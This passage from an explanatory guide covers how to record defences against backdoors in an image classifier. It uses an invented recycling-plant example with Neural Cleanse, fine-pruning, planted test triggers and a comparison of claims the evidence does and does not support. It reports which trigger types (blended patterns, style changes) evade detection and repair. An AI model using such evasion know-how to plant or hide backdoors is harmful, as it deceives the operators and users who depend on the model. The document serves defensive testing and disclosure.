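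**Origin of weights and data.** This field identifies the supplier, the base model and the source of the training data. ETSI recommends recording at least the source of each item of public data, such as a web address, and when the developer obtained it. If someone later reports that a website distributed poisoned pictures, the developer can check whether any entered the training set. "Unknown" is a useful entry because it shows that nobody could make this check.

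**Threat model.** The record should describe the attacker and list the attacks that the developer did not consider.

The **method and settings** field should give enough detail for another engineer to repeat the work. For pruning, it should include the layers, the criterion for choosing neurons and the rule for stopping. For an ensemble, it should include how the members vote and whether they share a base model or training data. For a certificate, it should include the limit and the share of test inputs covered. If the developer combined several measures, it should also include their order. ETSI notes in TR 104 222 that researchers are still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with one another.

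The record should explain where the clean data came from, why the developer trusts it and how much of it each step used. The developer should not run the final test on data used to choose the settings.

The record should give accuracy and attack success rate before and after the mitigation, with accuracy reported both overall and for each class. It should include the number of test cases as well as percentages, because 95% could mean 19 out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000. If nobody knows a trigger for the suspect model, the attack success rate must come from other models with planted backdoors, and the record should make this clear.

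**Adaptive tests.** This field describes each attack, what the attackers knew and how much effort they made. If there were no attacks, the entry should be "none".

**False-alarm rate.** An inspector should record how many clean models the method flagged and how many they tested.

**Known gaps.** These include failed tests, attacks that nobody tested and missing information about the model's origin.

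Someone has to sign and date the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Separately naming whoever planted the test backdoors helps readers see whether the tests were independent.

ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and testing it again. For pruning and inspection, even a small change to the weights requires a retest.

### An invented example

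A freelance developer supplied the recycling plant's classifier, which sorts pictures of waste into ten classes. The company inspected and fine-pruned it before use. To test both methods, the company trained 20 clean models of the same design on a public collection of waste pictures, then planted a backdoor in a copy of each. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and file hash | ResNet-18. Downloaded file: version 1.4, SHA-256 hash 3f9a1c07… Repaired file: version 1.4-r1, hash b82e604d… (the full record gives all 64 characters). The plant runs the repaired file without further compression. |
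| Origin of weights and data | The freelancer supplied the weights on 3 March 2026 and reported training them on 60,000 pictures from the web. The web addresses and the origin of the starting weights are unknown. |
| Threat model | The freelancer, or someone who posted pictures online, wants marked batteries to pass as plastic. They can change the training data or the weights, know the published defences and can put marked objects into the waste. Adversarial examples and break-ins to the plant's computers are out of scope. |
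| Method and settings | Neural Cleanse for all ten classes, with an alarm for an anomaly index above 2. Then fine-pruning of the last convolutional layer, which removed 180 of 512 filters and stopped before accuracy fell by more than four points. Then ten passes of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001. |
| Clean data | 6,000 pictures that staff took at the plant in April 2026: 3,000 for ranking filters and fine-tuning, 1,000 for the trigger search and the stopping rule, and 2,000 for the final test. |
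| Results before and after | Highest anomaly index: 1.6 before, 1.5 after. Overall accuracy: 94.0% before (1,880 of 2,000), 93.1% after (1,862). Accuracy on batteries: 96.0% before (192 of 200), 91.5% after (183). Attack success rate: unknown, because the search found no trigger. |
| Adaptive tests | Five additional patch backdoors that the company designed to survive pruning. The repair lowered the attack success rate below 5% in two models, but it was as high as 71% in the others. No attacks designed to evade the trigger search. |
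| False-alarm rate | The search flagged 1 of 20 clean models. |
| Known gaps | The search and the repair both performed poorly on blended patterns and changes of style. Nobody tested triggers that work on only one class, or whether later training on poisoned pictures would revive a backdoor. |
| Responsible person | The head of machine learning signed the record on 2 June 2026. An engineer from another team planted the test backdoors. |
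| Events that require a retest | Any change to the weights, camera or image processing, a new published attack on either method, or an unexplained battery in the plastic waste. Otherwise, 2 June 2027. |

The results for the 20 models with planted backdoors need a separate table. The last column gives the number of models in which the repair brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5%.

| Trigger | Models | Found by the search | Median ASR before | Median ASR after | ASR below 5% after |
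|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8 | 8 | 98% | 3% | 7 |
| Pattern blended into the picture | 6 | 2 | 97% | 24% | 1 |
| Change of style | 6 | 0 | 95% | 61% | 0 |

Because these samples are small, the true detection rate for patches could be as low as 69% by the one-sided 95% standard used earlier for test results. By the same standard, the repair might succeed on as few as 53% of patches, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

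The record also shows a problem that would not be visible from the inspection result alone. The attacker in the threat model wants to disguise batteries, so the trigger doesn't need to work on anything else. The company ran Neural Cleanse in its usual form, which can miss such triggers. The company should repeat the search using only pictures of batteries, once for each of the nine other classes. To know how much a clean result means, it would also need to run this search on models with planted backdoors of the same kind.

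The repair also caused 18 more errors on the 2,000 test pictures, nine of them on batteries. Overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but the share of batteries that the classifier missed rose from 4% to 8.5%. Since nobody had found a backdoor, the company has to decide whether possible protection against small patches is worth missing more ordinary batteries. The metal detector makes either choice safer, and its test results should accompany the record.

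### Claims that the evidence supports

A summary for customers or managers usually turns a record like this into a few sentences. The table shows how that can go wrong.

| Unsupported claim | Claim supported by the record |
|---|---|
| The model is free of backdoors. | A search for small triggers flagged none of the ten classes. In similar models, it found all eight planted patches but only two of 12 other triggers. |
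| Fine-pruning removed the backdoor. | Nobody found a backdoor in this model. In similar models, the repair lowered the attack success rate below 5% for seven of eight patches and one of 12 other triggers. |
| The repair did not affect accuracy. | Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.1% overall and from 96.0% to 91.5% on batteries. |
| The model is secure against attacks. | The company tested it for some kinds of backdoor. It did not test adversarial examples. |
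| The system complies with EN 304 223. | The record provides evidence for some of the standard's requirements on documentation and testing. |

"The model is free of backdoors" is too broad because it covers every possible trigger, while the company searched for only one kind. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" would not help much, because the reader still couldn't tell how hard the company had looked. The supported sentence is longer, but it lets a customer who worries about changes of style see that the inspection did not check for them.

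The last claim is too broad because a record of one mitigation cannot demonstrate compliance with all 13 principles of EN 304 223. The principles also cover matters such as staff training, incident plans and the secure disposal of data.

### How much to publish

A full record would help attackers as well as customers. An attacker who read the plant's record would know to use a change of style instead of a small patch. A company might therefore want to publish only that it "inspected and hardened" the model, but customers could not judge that claim.

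Keeping the name of the method secret offers little protection, because Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning are public and a malicious supplier can try both on a backdoored model before delivering it. The weakness against changes of style is also published. The company should therefore rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

The plant does have some secrets of this kind. One is the set of planted triggers for the final test, because a supplier who knew them could tune a detector or repair to pass it. The company can keep these triggers private, describe their general types and make new ones after a leak. It can also withhold the exact reference models and pictures, as long as the defence would still work if an attacker obtained them.

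Withholding known gaps is harder to justify, because the people who run the model need to know about them to choose other controls. Under EN 304 223, developers who cannot resolve a security threat must tell system operators about it, and operators must inform users. ETSI recommends including detailed descriptions of the risks, their possible effects and what to do about them. Similarly, in some cases where another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the amended AI Act requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

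A company can meet these needs with different versions of the record:

- A public summary gives the model version, the methods, the types of attack tested, the main results and the general limits.
- Customers who run the model also receive the settings, the results for each class and trigger type, and the known gaps, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- Auditors and authorities can see everything, including test logs and the planted triggers.

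The public summary should not give a better impression than the full record. In the example, it could leave out the exact settings of the style changes, but not the fact that the search missed all six.

A working trigger for a model already in use needs more caution, because anyone who learns it can use it immediately. The company should first take the model out of service or add another control, then privately warn the supplier and other known users. If it suspects the supplier, it can instead warn the website that distributes the model. EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders where to report such a finding.

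The company can publish the hash of the affected file to warn the public without revealing the trigger. Users can then check whether they have the same file. A fine-tuned or compressed copy has a different hash but may still contain the backdoor, so the warning should also name the original model and advise anyone with a modified copy to contact the company.

Publishing the trigger later lets other people check the finding and test their repairs. But some users will never see the warning or replace their copies, and the company cannot recall files they have already downloaded. The company therefore has to weigh the benefit to researchers against the risk to those users, and may decide to share the trigger only with people who can show they need it for testing.
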